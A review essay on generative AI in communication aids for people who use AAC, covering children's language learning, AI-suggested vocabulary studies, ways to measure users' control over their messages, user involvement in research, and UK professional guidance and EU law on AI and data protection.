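A young child may not yet have a finished thought to compare with a suggested sentence. After a visit to a farm, an adult can ask what happened, wait, and let the child put two or three symbols together. If the screen immediately offers "It was fun!", the child may accept it without working out an answer. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* adds that for minimally verbal autistic children, it can be unclear whether an AI-assisted choice reflects their intentions, especially if an adult influences the interaction.

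The evidence that AI harms language learning in AAC users is still indirect. Zisk and Niemeijer cite research in which people who wrote with AI did not retain what they had just written, and another study suggesting that doctors may lose skills after working with AI during colonoscopies. Both studies involved people who already had the relevant skills. Children learning their first words might lose more because they have fewer skills to rely on, or they might learn from seeing good sentences. Zisk and Niemeijer cite no study that followed such children. They also hold that independent, expert AAC users have the right to weigh the risks for themselves, so concern about beginners does not justify restricting everyone.

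### When AI suggests a child's vocabulary

AI can affect what a child says even if the child never uses it, because adults can use it to choose the words on the device. Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025), in *Helping or Homogenizing*, studied this with visual scene displays. These are photographs with areas, called hotspots, that play a spoken word or phrase when touched. In a picture of a school dance, for example, touching a friend's face might play the friend's name. These displays suit emergent communicators, people who are still learning to use symbols or language, because the words are linked to a familiar scene.

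The researchers recruited 17 trainee speech-language pathologists and analysed results from 16, after a software error affected one participant. Each trainee made two displays with Snap Scene, a commercial app without AI suggestions, and two with a prototype in which GPT-4o suggested hotspots that the trainee could edit, delete or add to. Half the displays were for play and half for talking about a past activity. The order of the tools varied between trainees.

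Each photograph came with a description of an imaginary child. One was a seven-year-old autistic boy who understood about 25 words, used about 10 spontaneously, and loved vehicles and playing with his sister Cara. The model received none of these details, partly for privacy, so the trainees had to personalise the display.

| Measure | Without AI suggestions | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to make a display | 77 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
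| Median number of hotspots | 3 | 5 |
| Total hotspots in 32 displays | 94 | 153 |
| Different hotspots among them | 51 | 56 |
| Displays with the recommended two to four hotspots | about 60% | 41% |
| Hotspots about people, activities or social interaction | 96% | 85% |
| Hotspots that were single words | 79% | 92% |
| Hotspots for building or maintaining relationships | 5.3% | 0.7% |

The AI saved 13.5 seconds per display, about 18%, and the trainees felt more confident in the results. They kept 62% of its suggestions unchanged. The single words were an improvement because a child can combine them in new ways. But many displays were more crowded than experts recommend, and more of the hotspots were about things in the background.

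With AI, the trainees made 59 more hotspots but only five more different ones, so the share of different hotspots fell from 54% to 37%. The total vocabulary did not shrink, and part of the fall in share occurred because people repeat obvious words when they add more labels to the same photographs. Zastudil and colleagues also report that the AI-assisted displays were more alike in a computer comparison of meanings, but the average similarity scores they print show the opposite.

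The loss of personal and social words is a clearer concern. The model could suggest "boy" but not the boy's name, and about four-fifths of the hotspots that trainees added themselves were personal. Hotspots with words for building relationships fell from about five without AI to one with it, though these numbers are very small. A child who can say "truck" still needs something like "Cara, play!" to invite his sister to join in.

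No children used the displays, so the study can't show whether the changes affected learning or conversation. The two apps also differed in small ways apart from the AI. Zastudil and colleagues expect parents and other carers to rely on suggestions even more than trainees did, because they know less about language development. The researchers didn't test this, and parents might be better than trainees at adding family names and private jokes.

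Here the adult gets the extra speed and the child bears the loss of control. Zastudil and colleagues suggest prompting the adult to consider whether the display includes personal words and words for socialising. If this took 14 seconds, it would use up all the time the AI had saved. The prompt would still be worthwhile for a display that a child uses for weeks, but perhaps not for one made during a five-minute game.

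Similar tools are already on sale. PRC-Saltillo's apps can generate a list of words for a new page once someone enters a topic and the number of words they want. Asking for a number is a simple protection against crowding that the research prototype lacked. But the list may not include any words the child would choose, so the child should help pick them where possible.

### The argument against waiting

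Some educators think schools are already too cautious. *Integrating AI-Enhanced AAC into the IEP* (Redmon and Del Monte, 2025) describes an American student who used switches and eye gaze and took ordinary classes in mathematics, science and robotics. She took English in a special education class because the school thought the writing would be too laborious. When someone asked whether she could use AI, the school refused, saying "AI is cheating". Staff instead offered her three ready-made answers, and she chose one.

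This arrangement gave her very little control and depended on how much her assistant knew about algebra, history or Edgar Allan Poe. For an assignment on Poe, one of the authors gave her six AI-generated statements about his style. She chose one containing the word "macabre", which most of the assistants present didn't know. She then picked a synonym from another AI-generated list because it was closer to what she meant.

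Redmon and Del Monte write that this was the first time her written work truly reflected her own voice. That seems too strong. Choosing from six statements conveys at most 2.6 bits of information, one bit more than choosing from three, and someone or something else wrote the options in both cases. She gained better options and the chance to refine a word. This was still a real improvement over what the school had actually offered her, which did not include independent writing.

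Redmon and Del Monte warn more broadly that if AAC users must wait until every concern has an answer, an existing gap will widen, because other students already use AI. They want students to select, edit and approve the AI's suggestions, and teachers to match the tool to the skill they are teaching. For example, sentence generation would be off when a student is learning to build a sentence.

*Reframing Writing Instruction for AAC Users*, an earlier article in the same series, also compares AI with a calculator, but to support its use. It argues that students may use a calculator when the lesson isn't about arithmetic, so students who use AAC should be able to use AI when the lesson isn't about producing text. This comparison is about getting past a barrier, while Zisk and Niemeijer's is about acquiring the skill. Both can be right for the same student at different times of day. But for a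 child who is still learning language, almost every conversation is also practice, so producing words may be part of the lesson all day.

The equity argument is strongest for students who know what they want to write but can't physically produce enough text. It is weaker for students who haven't learned to read, because most of their classmates learned to read and write before they had AI. Giving these students the same software as their classmates would not close that gap in literacy. Students who use AAC also need literacy teaching, and a school could easily mistake fluent AI paragraphs for evidence that they no longer need it.

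Redmon and Del Monte partly address this. In one of their sample goals, a student finds and corrects at least two inaccuracies in AI-generated writing, which teaches the checking that Zisk and Niemeijer fear students will miss. A good model may not make two mistakes, so the teacher might have to add some. In another goal, the student chooses three of six AI-generated sentences and puts them in order. The student can make 120 different paragraphs this way, but contributes none of the words.

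The article offers cases and sample plans but does not compare students who learned with and without AI. Del Monte also endorses Smart Prompt on Zyteq's product page, so she is not neutral about such tools. Her experience is still useful evidence that schools can refuse AI without offering anything better.

### Prompting children to repair their own sentences

AI could also support practice instead of replacing it. On page 40 of the Communication Matters booklet, Michael Clarke, Syed Billah and colleagues describe a tool they are developing for children who use speech-generating devices. It builds on how adults often supply the correct form of a word without thinking about it or stopping to teach it. A child says "I runned fast", the adult replies that the child ran really fast, and the child then self-corrects, saying "yeah, I ran fast". The team's earlier research found that such self-repair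 particularly helps language learning in children who use these devices.

The planned tool would help adults give a suitable reply during the conversation, then gently guide the child to correct the sentence on their own device. A correction button, by contrast, would change "runned" to "ran" itself, leaving the child nothing to correct.

Clarke and colleagues argue that ordinary LLMs are a poor fit for this because they produce fluent, complete sentences without accounting for where the symbols are on the child's device, how hard each one is to select or how much language the child knows. A fluent reply may therefore contain several words the child can't find. The team is also considering whether to put the prompts on the child's existing device or in a separate interface, and planned a workshop to ask AAC users, families and professionals which designs they would find useful or problematic.

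The tool would slow some conversations on purpose. If a repair takes three selections, a child using one switch at the average speed needs about 28 seconds, compared with 9 for a correction button. The extra time is worthwhile if the child learns the past tense from it, but Clarke and colleagues have not yet reported whether the tool works. Children also talk to get things done, and a prompt after every mistake would interrupt everyday requests, such as asking for a drink. The child should be able to dismiss the prompt with one selection, and an adult should leave prompts off when the child is upset or trying to report that someone has hurt them.

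## Testing whether a safeguard leaves the user in control

A tool that prompts a child to repair a sentence would do badly on most tests of communication aids, because the child makes more selections and speaks more slowly. Researchers usually judge an aid by words per minute, keystroke savings and error rate. They calculate words per minute by dividing the number of characters in the finished text by five, then by the minutes it took. Keystroke savings are the share of selections a user avoids compared with typing every character. To measure the error rate, researchers typically give people sentences to copy and count the wrong, missing and extra words.

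A system can improve on all three measures and still produce more statements the user did not mean. Suppose someone copies the same ten messages, totaling 50 words and 250 characters, with each of two systems. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Word prediction | Sentence suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 words per minute | 10 words per minute |
| Keystroke savings | 40% | 64% |
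| Wrong words | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Messages with the wrong meaning | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The first system makes slips such as "wan" for "want", but a partner can still follow every message. The second writes "can't" for "can" and "husband" for "hoist", so the user appears to refuse something they agreed to do in one message and to ask for a person instead of a piece of equipment in the other.

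In everyday conversation, users have no set sentence to copy, so a researcher who sees only the final text would find no error in "I can't do that", even if the user meant something else.

### What Frisch and colleagues would measure instead

Frisch and colleagues argue that any fixed set of technical measures is incomplete. Developers who rely on such a set tend to design for an imaginary standard user whose needs never change. The same person may want exact wording with a doctor but only the gist with a friend. Someone with ALS may want little help in the morning and whole sentences by the evening.

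| What matters to the user | What Frisch and colleagues suggest measuring |
|---|---|
| Saying the right thing | Whether the meaning matches, how often the user corrects the text or accepts a near miss, and whether the message achieved its purpose |
| Effort | Switch presses per selection, movement and visual search, and questionnaires about workload |
| Sounding like themselves | Whether the voice feels like an extension of the user |
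| Getting a turn | The delay before the user can signal that they want to speak, how often they succeed, and what partners thought of the timing |
| Changing abilities | A diary entry each time the device adapts, including whether it should have |

One suggestion is to use LLMs to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. A good judge would detect the difference between "can" and "can't", which an error rate counts the same as any other wrong word. But the comparison would still require knowing what the user intended.

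*It's Complicated* is a workshop paper that reports no trial of these methods and says that nobody has tested its proposed AI features with AAC users. The diary would be useful, for example, with the proposed feature that would detect when a user is tired and offer longer predictions. Longer predictions would reduce the number of selections, but a tired person may also be less able to check a long sentence.

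### Asking people whether they felt in control

The easiest way to measure control is to ask users about it, but the wording matters. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a study of AI and behaviour change, distinguishes a sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions, from psychological ownership, the feeling that a result is "mine". People may also claim authorship of AI text without feeling that it is theirs.

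*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) used seven-point scales to measure agency and ownership in people preparing for a negotiation. The agency questions covered whether people controlled the process, whether they could revise or ignore suggestions, and whether the system constrained them. The ownership questions covered whether the result felt like their own work and reflected their own reasoning, and whether they felt responsible for it. An AAC user could answer similar questions, but not after every message, because six answers would take an average one-switch user about 55 seconds even if each needed only one selection.

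People also mean different things by ownership. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 17 participants linked it to how much of the work they had done, and 14 to whether the ideas were theirs. Others mentioned their wording or the thought they had put in. Someone who types "iwtgh" and picks "I want to go home" supplied the idea but few of the letters, so a single ownership score would be hard to interpret. Separate questions about meaning, wording and timing would be clearer.

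In the same study, every design that added extra steps or limited access to the AI raised ownership scores compared with ordinary ChatGPT. A researcher who relied on these scores might therefore approve a safeguard that slows users down without catching any mistakes.

Personalisation may have less effect on users' sense of ownership than makers expect. *Vibe Interventions* cites earlier research in which people felt more ownership of generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when it was only personalised. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, people disowned work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions, which is what many communication aids ask users to do. But respondents felt strong ownership of some tasks they could not have completed without AI, and an AAC user might feel the same about a long sentence written with AI. None of these studies focused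 on AAC.

Users' expectations also affect their ratings. In Weinberg and colleagues' study of interfaces for making jokes, Full-auto offered less control than Keywords but got fewer negative ratings for matching people's intentions. An interface that offers control and fails to deliver it may annoy people more than one that never offered it.

Some researchers try to measure agency indirectly. In one method, people estimate the time between their action and its result. They tend to judge the gap as shorter when they feel they caused the result. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, notes doubts about whether such methods predict what matters to users and uses a six-item questionnaire instead. Time estimates would be especially hard to interpret on a communication aid, where the delay varies with the model and the internet connection.

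### Counting edits and rejections

Researchers can also watch what people do. Weinberg and colleagues recorded participants' screens and classified 327 actions, such as choosing a keyword or asking for another joke. One participant often used the suggestions only for ideas, which a count of accepted jokes would have missed.

If a user accepts 95 of 100 suggestions unchanged, the suggestions may be excellent, or editing may take so long that the user puts up with poor ones. A researcher could tell which by making editing easier for a week. If the user starts changing many more suggestions, they were probably settling for some of the earlier ones. A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous, since rejecting suggestions took Weinberg little time, but the same rate would make a system almost useless to a switch user.

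A more direct test of a review step is to plant mistakes. In a practice session, with the user's agreement, the researcher could remove "not" from a few suggestions and count how many of these errors the user catches. This would show whether the user can spot such errors, but the user may check less carefully when a friend is waiting for an answer.

### Comparing the message with what the user meant

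The strongest evidence comes from knowing what someone wants to say before the AI suggests anything. There are several ways to set this up:

- **A sentence to copy.** The researcher can score it exactly, but the participant isn't expressing a thought of their own.
- **A goal**, such as getting a partner to move a chair. Participants choose their own words, and the researcher can see whether the partner understood. But a rude or childish sentence may still get the chair moved.
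- **The participant's own message, recorded in advance.** This is closest to real conversation, but spelling ten words takes an average one-switch user about eight minutes. Having already composed the message, they may also find it easier to enter again with the AI. Recording only the essential words or choosing a picture would be quicker.

Frisch and colleagues say that measuring intent is a significant challenge. They recommend testing with names, acronyms and other rare words, and asking participants to write something they expect the system to handle poorly. A test that uses only common phrases will miss many cases where a model pushes the user towards ordinary wording.

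A user may still be in control when their final message differs from what they first intended. For example, they may have seen a better joke among the suggestions and changed their mind. The researcher should therefore ask whether the user missed the difference, accepted it to save time or preferred it.

Detecting rare mistakes takes a long test. If a system makes no errors of meaning in 20 messages, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, or seven wrong messages a day for someone who speaks 50. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 messages without an error. Spelling out 300 five-word messages beforehand with a single switch would take about 19 hours.

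### Living with the system

Only everyday use can produce that many messages without exhausting people. It can also show whether users stop checking after a month, turn the AI off or avoid certain subjects. Frisch and colleagues suggest that users review their logs and rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much agency they kept. Rating 20 messages a week would take a one-switch user about six minutes if each message needs two selections. But users may not remember exactly what they meant, and logging can change what people say, as Weinberg found when he began to swear less.

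A long study also needs a comparison. If a person with ALS communicates less after six months, the cause may be the safeguard or the progression of the disease. Researchers could turn the safeguard on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare how much the same person communicates with and without it. This would work for a confirmation step, but not for a safeguard with lasting effects, such as one meant to protect a child's language learning.

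Frisch and colleagues also recommend the Communicative Participation Item Bank, a questionnaire about how difficult people find everyday situations such as fast-moving conversations. It can show whether someone is taking part more easily, but not whether the AI or the user chose the words.

### What researchers have paid attention to

In *Before the Technological Fix*, Ibrahim, Griffiths and colleagues (2026) reviewed 65 papers on AI and AAC from 2005 to May 2025 and asked what problem the work in each was meant to solve.

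| How the papers framed the problem | Papers out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Technology, such as prediction speed or accessibility | 43 |
| The user's body, abilities or activities | 19 |
| Time and relationships in conversation, such as turn-taking | 11 |
| Research methods, such as how to involve users | 3 |

The numbers add up to more than 65 because some papers fit several categories. Even papers that addressed the timing of conversation mostly measured success by keystroke savings or words per minute. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that better prediction can, in practice, raise users' speed to about 40 words per minute at most, far below ordinary speech. If they are right, faster typing alone won't be enough for users to take part in a conversation, so researchers also need to test whether partners wait and whether users can claim a turn.

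The review is still in progress and covers only two databases. The first author categorised most of the papers, and colleagues checked the work weekly. Most of the team are AAC researchers who favour a more social view of communication. The categories describe the problem each paper was meant to solve, so a paper about technology may still include a careful study of control.

*A Stakeholder Value Framework for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Zolyomi, Koushik and colleagues, 2025) describes what people care about in AAC, based on a survey of 13 AAC users and 14 conversation partners, interviews with seven of those users and a review of 45 papers. The survey and interviews produced five themes: ease, fulfilment, acceptance, adaptation and safety. The literature review added performance, autonomy, justice and the goals of designers and businesses.

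The autonomy theme came from the papers, but this doesn't show that users care little about autonomy, because the interviewers never asked directly what people valued, and the themes overlap. One mother described her daughter's frustration at being unable "to use the exact words she wants", which is clearly about control, but the researchers discussed it under the theme of ease. Privacy came up only twice, though one interviewee wanted a face lock to keep his device private.

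The framework is useful for deciding what to test. For example, one user warned that stress in an emergency could make it hard to communicate quickly and accurately, so designers should test a review step under time pressure as well as in a quiet room. Zolyomi and colleagues also point to a possible conflict between autonomy and acceptance. A polite suggestion might make a user more acceptable to strangers while making the message less their own, so a test that measures only acceptance could favour the wrong design.

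### Involving AAC users from the start

Wade and Pickford describe Smartbox's process on page 61 of the Communication Matters booklet. It is a version of the "double diamond", which has four stages: discovering what people need, defining the problem, developing solutions and delivering one. Users are partners at every stage, not just testers at the end. They acknowledge that it is hard to ask people what they want before anyone knows what is technically possible, and hard to work fast without making participation superficial.

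Smartbox has a commercial interest in presenting its process well, and the abstract omits how many users took part and which features they changed or rejected. Pickford's part of the talk was due to cover where companies can do better. A list of features that Smartbox dropped because users objected would be stronger evidence of the users' influence.

Blasko, Light and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about AAC users without AAC users*, go further, calling for AAC users to lead and co-create all research, technology development and training that affects them. They warn of tokenism, where an organisation includes someone only for show. In a plain-language summary, Ristow (2025) explains that users should help choose the research questions and measures, and that researchers should pay them as they would consultants. The standard in AssistiveWare's *AAC users deserve more than crumbs*, a maker's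 blog post written from an AAC user's perspective, is that enough AAC users hold leadership positions to veto a bad decision, which is demanding but easier to check than a promise to listen.

*Spurring innovation in AAC technology through collaborative dreaming and needs finding*, by Lorah, MacNeil and colleagues, shows one way to involve AAC users in research. A researcher who uses AAC helped design the study of AI in communication aids and led the interviews with eight of the 13 participants. AAC users on the team also changed the number, content and wording of the questions. But each interview lasted no more than an hour, and an average one-switch user can spell only 78 words in that time. Participants could ask for the questions in advance, which helps. Zolyomi and colleagues let most of their interviewees answer in writing at their own pace.

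*Directions for inclusive AAC research* (Steffen, Light and colleagues, 2026) found 57 studies of adults with cerebral palsy who use AAC. Only seven (12%) had involved an AAC user in carrying out the research.

### Small samples, stand-ins and short trials

*State of the Art in AAC* (Curtis, Neate and Vazquez Gonzalez, 2022) reviewed 562 articles on high-tech AAC published up to 2021. The median study had five participants, and none of the articles reported a randomised controlled trial. The review predates most LLM-based aids, but several of the newer studies are no larger.

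A test with five people can reveal a serious flaw but can also easily miss one. If a safeguard causes trouble for one user in ten, a group of five has a 59% chance of including nobody affected. Five people also can't represent every combination of access method, literacy and disability. Recruiting more is difficult because AAC users are few and taking part can be exhausting. Collecting many messages from each person gives a better picture of those individuals but doesn't make the group more representative.

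Some researchers test with stand-ins for AAC users, such as family members, therapists or people without disabilities. Curtis and colleagues found that 20.7% of studies did this. A therapist may know a lot about a client's needs, and a non-disabled tester can find broken buttons without tiring an AAC user, but neither can report whether a sentence was what the user meant.

Testing with stand-ins can also produce misleading results about speed. For example, the phone typists who tried SpeakFaster were a poor guide to how useful it is for someone who needs several seconds per keystroke. Results about control could mislead in the opposite direction, because someone who can retype a sentence in a few seconds has little reason to accept a bad suggestion. A review step tested on fast typists will therefore probably look more effective than it is for a person using a single switch.

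## Design guidelines, professional guidance and law

Manufacturers can decide whether to include a safeguard, and whether to test it with AAC users, unless a rule requires them to. Researchers, a professional body and lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI that apply to communication aids. Most are advisory, and the binding ones contain little guidance on how much speed a user should give up for control.

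### From a code of practice to guidelines

The British effort began with a workshop at a national AAC conference in 2023, which Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller (2024) describe in *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*. They asked participants about using AI to speed up communication and to generate new language. Participants saw many possible benefits. They also worried about bias in the models, and wanted to be sure that users had really authored what their devices said. They broadly supported a code of practice, but asked how to design it and what it should contain. The participants had all chosen to attend a session on AI, so their support doesn't show what most AAC users think.

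The organisers of Communication Matters' study day in Leeds, *AAC and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed the same three researchers as leaders of a workshop. By April 2026, the work seemed to be heading towards guidelines instead of a code. The University of Dundee's *Development of AI-AAC guidelines for design and practice* (2026) is a record of an invited talk, but the guidelines do not appear to be public yet.

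The difference between a code and guidelines could matter to users, because a company can sign up to a code and somebody can then check whether it complies, whereas guidelines usually leave companies to judge themselves. A code would also need precise wording. It is easier to check whether a device has an exam mode that turns generative AI off, which Slaughter and Griffiths proposed in September 2026, than whether it "preserves authorship".

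### Three lists of principles

Other researchers have published design principles. Konadl (2024) drew nine requirements from 19 papers, grouped them into five principles and built a German-language prototype at the University of Regensburg, as described in *A Generative AI-Based Approach to Support Automated Utterance Generation*. *Human-Computer Interaction guidelines for complex Augmentative and Alternative Communication systems* (Gama, 2024), a dissertation from the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, proposes three principles. Francesca Sephton's guidance, summarised on page 19 of the Communication Matters booklet, is for AAC professionals rather than developers.

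| | Konadl | Gama | Sephton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis | Published research and theories of communication | Two literature reviews, and design sessions with two AAC users and two familiar listeners | Interviews with four professionals and a workshop with four AAC users |
| Main principles | Suit the situation, adapt to the user, write complete sentences, keep the conversation coherent, and work repeatedly | Be reliable, customisable and adaptable | Inclusion, transparency and control, the AAC users' priorities |
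| Speed | Sentences must appear immediately | AI could reduce the effort of composing messages | AI could make communication more efficient |
| Control | The user can change a sentence before the device speaks it | AI should let users express their own personalities | AI should preserve agency, authorship and different ways of communicating |
| Rule for when speed and control conflict | None | None in the three principles | None in the abstract |

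All three lists recommend AI that saves effort and still sounds like the user. They differ on how much the device should decide. Konadl wants it to detect whether a conversation is formal or informal, so that the user doesn't have to. His prototype records what the conversation partner says and searches it for expressions from a fixed list. If a waiter who is also a friend uses the polite German "Sie", the device may write a stiff reply. The user can choose the informal version instead, but this takes extra effort. Sephton's participants, who put control and transparency first, might prefer to choose the style themselves.

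Gama's principles could also conflict with each other. A device that adapts may produce different sentences from the same keywords a month later, which makes it less predictable for someone who relies on knowing what it will do.

Konadl comes closest to stating the conflict between speed and control. He requires that generated sentences appear immediately and that users can modify them before speaking. His prototype meets both requirements by showing a sentence at once and waiting for the user to press a button. But editing still takes time, and he sets no limit on the total delay. The products he compared, from 11 AAC companies, all let users edit before speaking. He left speed out of the comparison because it depends on the hardware. He suggests that users may want less AI support in some conversations, but leaves the right amount to future research.

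Konadl's own test shows why the chance to edit matters. Given the German words for "work" and "stressful", the prototype wrote "Ich hab' aktuell echt gut zu tun in der Arbeit". Konadl translates this as a remark about stress, but it is closer to "I've got plenty to do at work", which is milder and almost cheerful. The prototype used the right level of formality in 58 of 61 formal sentences and 57 of 61 informal ones. But he had written a separate prompt for each of the 61 restaurant exchanges, after earlier versions sometimes produced letter templates or instructions, so the results may not carry over to other conversations. No AAC users took part.

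### What the Royal College expects of therapists

In May 2026, the Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT), the profession's UK body, published principles for using AI, which it describes as a response to strong interest from members (RCSLT, 2026). RCSLT's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* contains twelve principles, most of them about therapists' own use of AI for assessments, reports and therapy materials. It mentions communication aids only briefly, but it tells therapists to examine AI features built into these aids as critically as any other AI tool, even if the features are not labelled as AI.

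A therapist who sets up a communication aid that uses generative AI should explain what data it collects and whether any of it leaves the organisation. If the AI affects therapy or uses personal data, the therapist should seek informed consent in a way the person can understand. The therapist should also know that models may be less accurate or more biased for AAC users, and keep checking whether the AI helps people take part in conversations.

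The rule on confidentiality limits how therapists can personalise a device. Therapists must not enter names, case details or transcripts into an AI tool unless their organisation has approved it for secure clinical use. Users can type their own medical history into an online writing tool, but a therapist needs that approval to put the same history into a custom instruction. This protects the user's privacy, but someone who can't write the instruction alone may have to wait for the approval or do without the personalisation.

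One RCSLT principle is that therapists should review and verify all AI outputs before use. This makes sense for a clinical report but is unworkable for everyday speech if applied literally, because a therapist would have to approve every AI-assisted sentence before the user of a communication aid could say it. RCSLT presumably did not intend this, and a future edition could make clear that users review their own messages. It could also advise therapists on what to do when a user can't read the suggestions, or when checking them takes so long that the user misses their turn to speak.

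RCSLT presents the principles as a framework to use alongside the standards of the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates therapists in the UK. The principles do not bind manufacturers.

Neither the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) nor ISAAC appears to have published an equivalent statement on generative AI in communication aids. ASHA's magazine has discussed doubts about AAC users' authorship, and a talk at an ISAAC conference recommended considering brain–computer interfaces, personal voices and LLMs separately because each raises different issues, but these are the views of individual writers and speakers. ISAAC did take a firm position on facilitated communication, but only after the technique had been in use for decades.

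### The EU ban on exploiting disability

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must apply:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
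2. The system exploits one of these vulnerabilities.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The company doesn't have to intend the result. One of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacity of people with mental disabilities to get them to buy expensive medical products. A communication aid could do something similar if, whenever its own subscription came up, it steered people who struggle to read towards "Yes, renew it" and they lost a lot of money as a result.

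A model that predicts an AAC user's vocabulary badly would not normally meet these conditions, because it slows the person down but doesn't exploit their disability to change their behaviour.

Moulam reads more protection into the Act than it contains. The passages Moulam quotes as Sections 92 and 108 of the Act are points in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Under point 92, a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a disabled person. This helps a regulator judge the fourth condition, but it doesn't create a general duty to protect AAC users from disadvantage. Under point 108, an app does not exploit disabled people merely by being inaccessible to them. Most of the risks on Moulam's list, such as worse predictions, a confusing consent button or a voice that needs a subscription, therefore fall outside the ban unless something more manipulative is involved.

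The Act entered into force in August 2024, not in August 2026 as Moulam writes, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The Act can cover devices made outside the EU, as Moulam says, but it doesn't cover every device that an EU company sells abroad. A manufacturer's duties depend on whether it supplies the system in the EU or whether people use the system's output there.

### The duty to mark AI-generated content

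Moulam is broadly right that AI-generated content must be identifiable, but the main duty does not require a label that a conversation partner can see or hear. Under Article 50(2), the company that provides a generative system must mark the system's text, audio, images and video in a form that software can detect, and must make a way of detecting the mark available, neither of which requires extra selections from the user.

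The transparency duty has exceptions for AI that assists with standard editing and AI that doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) apply these exceptions to AAC by name. They exempt technology that "only transforms authentic human input" to help disabled people communicate, because it doesn't change the meaning, but they don't exempt paraphrasing that changes the style, structure and meaning.

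The Commission does not go through the features of communication aids one by one. The table applies its guidelines to some of them.

| What the device does | Must the company mark the output? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a single word | No | The Commission excludes very short outputs, including single words |
| Changes "runned" to "ran" | No | Correcting grammar is standard editing |
| Speaks typed words in a custom voice | No | The Commission lists custom voices for disabled people as exempt |
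| Expands "iwtgh" to "I want to go home" | Probably not | It expresses the user's input without changing the meaning |
| Expands "home" to "I'd love to go home when you have a moment" | Unclear | The keyword came from the user, but the wish and the polite tone did not |
| Rewrites a complaint as a cheerful request | Probably | It changes the style and meaning |
| Writes a reply with no input from the user | Probably | There is no human input to transform |

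The exemption depends on meaning, which software can't reliably check. The device may not detect a change from "can" to "can't", and the user may miss it too. A cautious company could therefore mark every generated sentence. Anyone who then checked the user's emails with a detection tool would see that AI was involved, even if the user had chosen every idea. This could add to the suspicion that AAC users already face.

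Live conversation may qualify for another exemption. The Commission allows companies to leave immediate, unrecorded output unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed to it know it comes from AI. A single notice at the start could be enough, and the company could show it on a screen facing the partner so that the user doesn't have to spend time explaining.

Article 50(1) creates a separate duty to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. According to the European Commission, the duty doesn't cover AI outputs that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. Someone who reads a suggestion and chooses to speak it should meet this test. If the device answers by itself, the conversation partner is arguably talking to an AI and needs to be told. The Commission warns that the possibility of human review isn't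 enough, so a company probably couldn't avoid the duty by adding a cancel button that users don't have time to press.

Users have few duties under these rules. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what they produce, although the company that supplies the system must still comply. An AAC user who gives paid talks is acting professionally, so this exemption would not cover them. Even then, the Act requires visible labels only on certain content, such as deep fakes and some texts published to inform the public.

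The marking duty began on 2 August 2026. A summary by the law firm Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, explains that companies with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. That grace period has now ended. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, adds that companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August, and that the EU's code of practice on marking is voluntary.

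### Medical devices and high-risk AI

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it to compensate for a disability. The maker's stated purpose therefore matters as much as what the software does. The same typing app could be a medical device if its maker sells it to people who can't speak, and ordinary software if sold as a convenience.

The maker of a medical device must manage its risks, provide evidence that it is safe and works as intended, monitor it after sale, and report serious incidents. If an update caused a device to turn "I'm allergic to penicillin" into "I'm not allergic to penicillin", and a hospital gave the person the drug, the company might have to report the language error as a medical-device incident. The rules help much less when a device makes a sentence too polite, because that is unlikely to injure anyone.

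The AI Act places stricter duties on high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the device. Makers of the lowest-risk devices normally certify their own products, so many communication apps would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, though a speech implant would be covered.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act's timetable shortly before the rules were due to take effect. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for high-risk uses such as education and employment to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

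A communication aid could also become high-risk because of how it gathers context. Knowing the user's emotion helped Lacosse and colleagues' model expand abbreviations, and a device could detect it with a camera. But the Act treats systems that infer emotions from a person's face or voice as high-risk, and bans them in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. A student may therefore have to select an emotion by hand or accept less accurate suggestions.

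### Personal data and freedom of expression

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK equivalent apply to companies that process users' messages. Messages often contain health information, which companies can process only under stricter conditions, such as with the person's explicit consent. Users also have the right to get a copy of their data, have it deleted in many circumstances and, in some cases, move it to another company. Moving their data could save people who change devices from rebuilding years of stored phrases.

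If a company relies on consent, users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A one-switch user who can consent with two selections but needs eight to withdraw would spend nearly a minute longer withdrawing, and the company would struggle to argue that the two are equally easy.

Conversation partners also have rights under data protection law. The law exempts purely personal activities, so a user can generally keep a private record of a chat with a friend. The exemption doesn't extend to a company that stores or analyses the friend's words on its servers.

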